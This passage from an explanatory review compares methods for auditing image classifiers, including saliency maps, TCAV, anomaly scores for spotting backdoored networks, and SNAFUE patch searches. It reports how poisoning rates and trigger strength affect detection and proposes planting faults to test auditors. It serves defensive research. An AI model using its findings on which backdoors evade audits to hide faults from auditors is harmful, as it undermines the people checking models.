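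The maps also gave false alarms. On pictures with the tag, maps from normal networks resembled a map of the tag alone, with similarities of 0.41 to 0.81 depending on the method and dataset. Even a user who suspected the tag could therefore see it highlighted when the network ignored it.

TCAV did better on false alarms, but it could only detect cues that researchers had included among the tested concepts. Of those, it detected the tag and the stripes but missed the blur. When the cue was not included, a statistical test found no difference between the concept scores of the spurious and normal networks. TextCAVs has the same limit. Even testing the right concept may not be enough. *Probing the Probes* (2025) finds that concept activation vectors often classify pictures accurately while relying heavily on features that merely accompany the concept, so a vector labelled "fork" might partly represent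 plates.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Only some participants knew about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings. SmoothGrad is a saliency method that averages gradients over noisy copies of a picture. The last method in the table shows the training pictures that most influenced a prediction.

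| Explanation | Normal network, not warned | Spurious network, not warned | Normal network, warned | Spurious network, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the spurious network. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective without a warning. The medians support a slightly milder conclusion, because unwarned participants with SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the spurious network one point below the normal one, while those without explanations rated the two equally. For TCAV, the gap was one point with or without the warning. The explanations may have made people more wary without giving them enough reason to reject the network, although medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to establish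 this. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also argues that some explanations may be effective for unknown cues.

### Telling abnormal networks from normal ones

*Auditing Visualizations* supplies the baseline that the comparison of saliency maps lacked. The researchers used twelve normal ResNet-50 networks, which differed only in the random seed for training, and 24 abnormal ones. For each picture, they computed

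anomaly score = (average distance from the suspect network's visualisation to the normal ones) / (average distance between two normal visualisations)

A score near 1 means the suspect network differs from the normal networks about as much as the normal networks differ from each other. The researchers averaged the score over 50 ordinary photographs and counted a network as detected if its average exceeded that of every normal network. An additional normal network would meet this condition by chance about one time in 13.

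All five methods detected at least nine of the ten networks with drastic changes, such as training on very noisy pictures. The table shows how many of the other 14 networks they detected. Integrated gradients is a saliency method that adds up gradients along a path from a reference picture to the real one. Caricatures are feature visualisations that show what one layer represents in a given photograph.

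| Method | Planted backdoor (6) | Class number printed on pictures (4) | One class missing from training (3) | Faces blurred in training (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| GradCAM | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided GradCAM | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Caricatures | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A second test measured whether the anomaly score was higher for pictures on which the network behaved abnormally. Integrated gradients, which had detected only one of the six backdoored networks from ordinary photographs, ranked a picture with the trigger above one without it 94% to 99% of the time. The method reacts strongly to the trigger only when someone supplies a picture that contains it. The results of Adebayo and colleagues follow the same pattern.

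Real backdoors would probably be harder to detect than those in the study, half of which came from poisoning 30% to 50% of the training data. The twelve disclosed trojans in the benchmark of Casper and colleagues came from poisoning about 0.5%. Also, few auditors would have twelve normal networks of the same design.

*Auditing Visualizations* uses the term "counterauditing" for this approach of planting corrupted networks to check whether auditors discover them. It can also be applied to language models. The SaTML conference that hosted the image competition also held one for finding trojans in language models, and Casper and colleagues recommend extending benchmarks like theirs to these models.

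### Searching a network with nothing planted

*Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) tested SNAFUE on ordinary ImageNet classifiers before the trojan benchmark appeared. Earlier researchers had studied visualisations and tried patches by hand to find nine cases in which pasting one natural photograph into another changed a classifier's answer. SNAFUE found working patches for all nine without human help, and in most cases the patches showed features similar to those already known.

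This is as close to a known answer as one can get with an unmodified network, but the nine cases are not a random sample of faults. People had found all of them with related tools, so the list leaves out any fault those tools had missed.

The researchers then widened the search to all 1,000 classes. For each class, they tried to make the network classify its pictures as each of the five classes with which it was most often confused. For example, they found that cats make the network classify envelopes as cartons, and that young children make it classify tandem bicycles as tricycles. Of the 50,000 patches, 6.9% worked on at least half of the pictures. The best patch did so for 963 of the 5,000 pairs of classes.

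The control used pieces cut from the centre of pictures of the target class, and 10.4% of these reached the same level, so SNAFUE's photographs were somewhat less effective than actual pieces of the target. Some of the successes may not be faults. In one case, pasting African elephants into pictures of hippopotamuses changed the classifier's answer to "Indian elephant", which is nearly right.

For dissimilar classes, the researchers tried to turn ten kinds of clothing into ten kinds of traffic object, such as street signs. They chose these classes because clothing often appears with people, and a vehicle that fails to detect pedestrians is dangerous. Only one of 1,000 patches worked on at least half of the pictures. Of the 1,000, 54% worked on at least one picture, but that is easy to achieve. With 50 pictures per class, a patch that fools the network 1.5% of the time has a 53% chance of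 doing so at least once.

Casper and colleagues can't tell whether SNAFUE missed better patches or few exist. In an ordinary network, researchers can check the faults a method reports but not how many it misses.

Pasting a patch into many pictures shows that it changes the classifier's answer, but not why. The patches that changed the answer from redbone to vizsla, both dog breeds, showed brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass. Someone would have to vary these features separately to find out which matter.

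### Reliances in CLIP and YOLOv8

Li and colleagues applied SAIA, the agent they had tested on 130 assembled models, to two networks in practical use, CLIP and a version of the object detector YOLOv8 trained for autonomous driving. According to SAIA, CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers and on traditional laboratories to recognise scientists, while YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians and responds more strongly to bikers seen from behind or at a 45-degree angle.

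The agent first checked each description on generated pictures. The researchers then selected real photographs with and without the reported attribute and compared the average scores. These scores also allow a comparison with the planted reliances, whose strength α is the share of the score that disappears without the attribute:

α = 1 − (average score without the attribute) / (average score with it)

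| Concept | Generated: with / without | Real: with / without | α, generated | α, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (CLIP) | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Scientist (CLIP) | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Wine glass (CLIP) | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Biker (YOLOv8) | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| Pedestrian (YOLOv8) | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.86 |

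The benchmark's main tests used α = 0.5 and α = 0.9, but eight of the ten values here are below 0.5. This is direct evidence that planted faults can be stronger than those found in practice. SAIA still found differences in the right direction every time, which is encouraging. The comparison is rough for CLIP, because its similarity scores are usually well above zero even for unrelated pictures, which makes α look smaller than it is.

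The real photographs provide limited evidence because a pedestrian on a crosswalk may also be closer to the camera and less hidden than one elsewhere. These differences could explain much of the gap between 0.49 and 0.07. Replacing the crosswalk with plain road in the same photograph would isolate its effect. Some reliances may also not be faults, since a classroom is good evidence that an adult in a picture is a teacher. Li and colleagues leave that judgement to the user. They also warn that the agent's language model has biases, which may limit the explanations it generates.

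Other recent work also searches unmodified networks. According to *DEXTER* (2025), none of the five most important features for "dog sled" in one ResNet-50 includes a sled. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) automates the search in a vision transformer and gives examples for "freight car" and "hummingbird". Its method looks for concepts that the network relies on for a class but that rarely appear with it in unbiased data. If the available pictures share the training data's bias, the search could miss the most common shortcuts. For example, if nearly every X-ray of arthritis at a hospital carried a tag, the tag wouldn't look rare in that hospital's pictures.

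### Using a benchmark score to choose a method

Benchmark scores can help a team choose which methods to try when checking its own image classifier for faults, but the team needs some results from that classifier before it can trust the methods.

1. List the kinds of fault that would matter, such as an object in the background or a texture, and what is available, such as the network's weights or a clean model. Rule out methods that need something the team does not have.
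2. Compare the methods' scores on similar triggers instead of their overall averages. A method that reveals patches well may be useless for textures.
3. Drop methods that fail on strong triggers of the relevant kind, unless there is a specific reason for the failure that would not apply here. Keep two or three methods that succeed on different triggers.
4. Plant new faults in copies of the team's classifier, at several strengths. Some should involve cues that fit the class, such as bark for cicadas. Give the copies to colleagues who don't know which classes have faults, and let them answer "no fault".
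5. Record how often the colleagues find each kind of fault and how often they report one in an unaffected class.
6. Run the best methods on the real classifier. Check every suspected fault by changing only that feature in new photographs, and compare the effect with that of an unrelated change.

The results of step 5 show how much work to expect in step 6. In a hypothetical example, colleagues find 25% of the weak faults and report a fault in 5% of the unaffected classes. If ten of the real classifier's 1,000 classes have a weak fault, the search would produce two or three correct reports and about 50 false ones.

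The same rates help the team interpret a search that finds nothing. The method would miss a single strong fault only 10% of the time, but a single weak one 75% of the time. The team could be fairly confident that the classifier had no strong fault of the kinds planted, but it would have learned little about weak ones.
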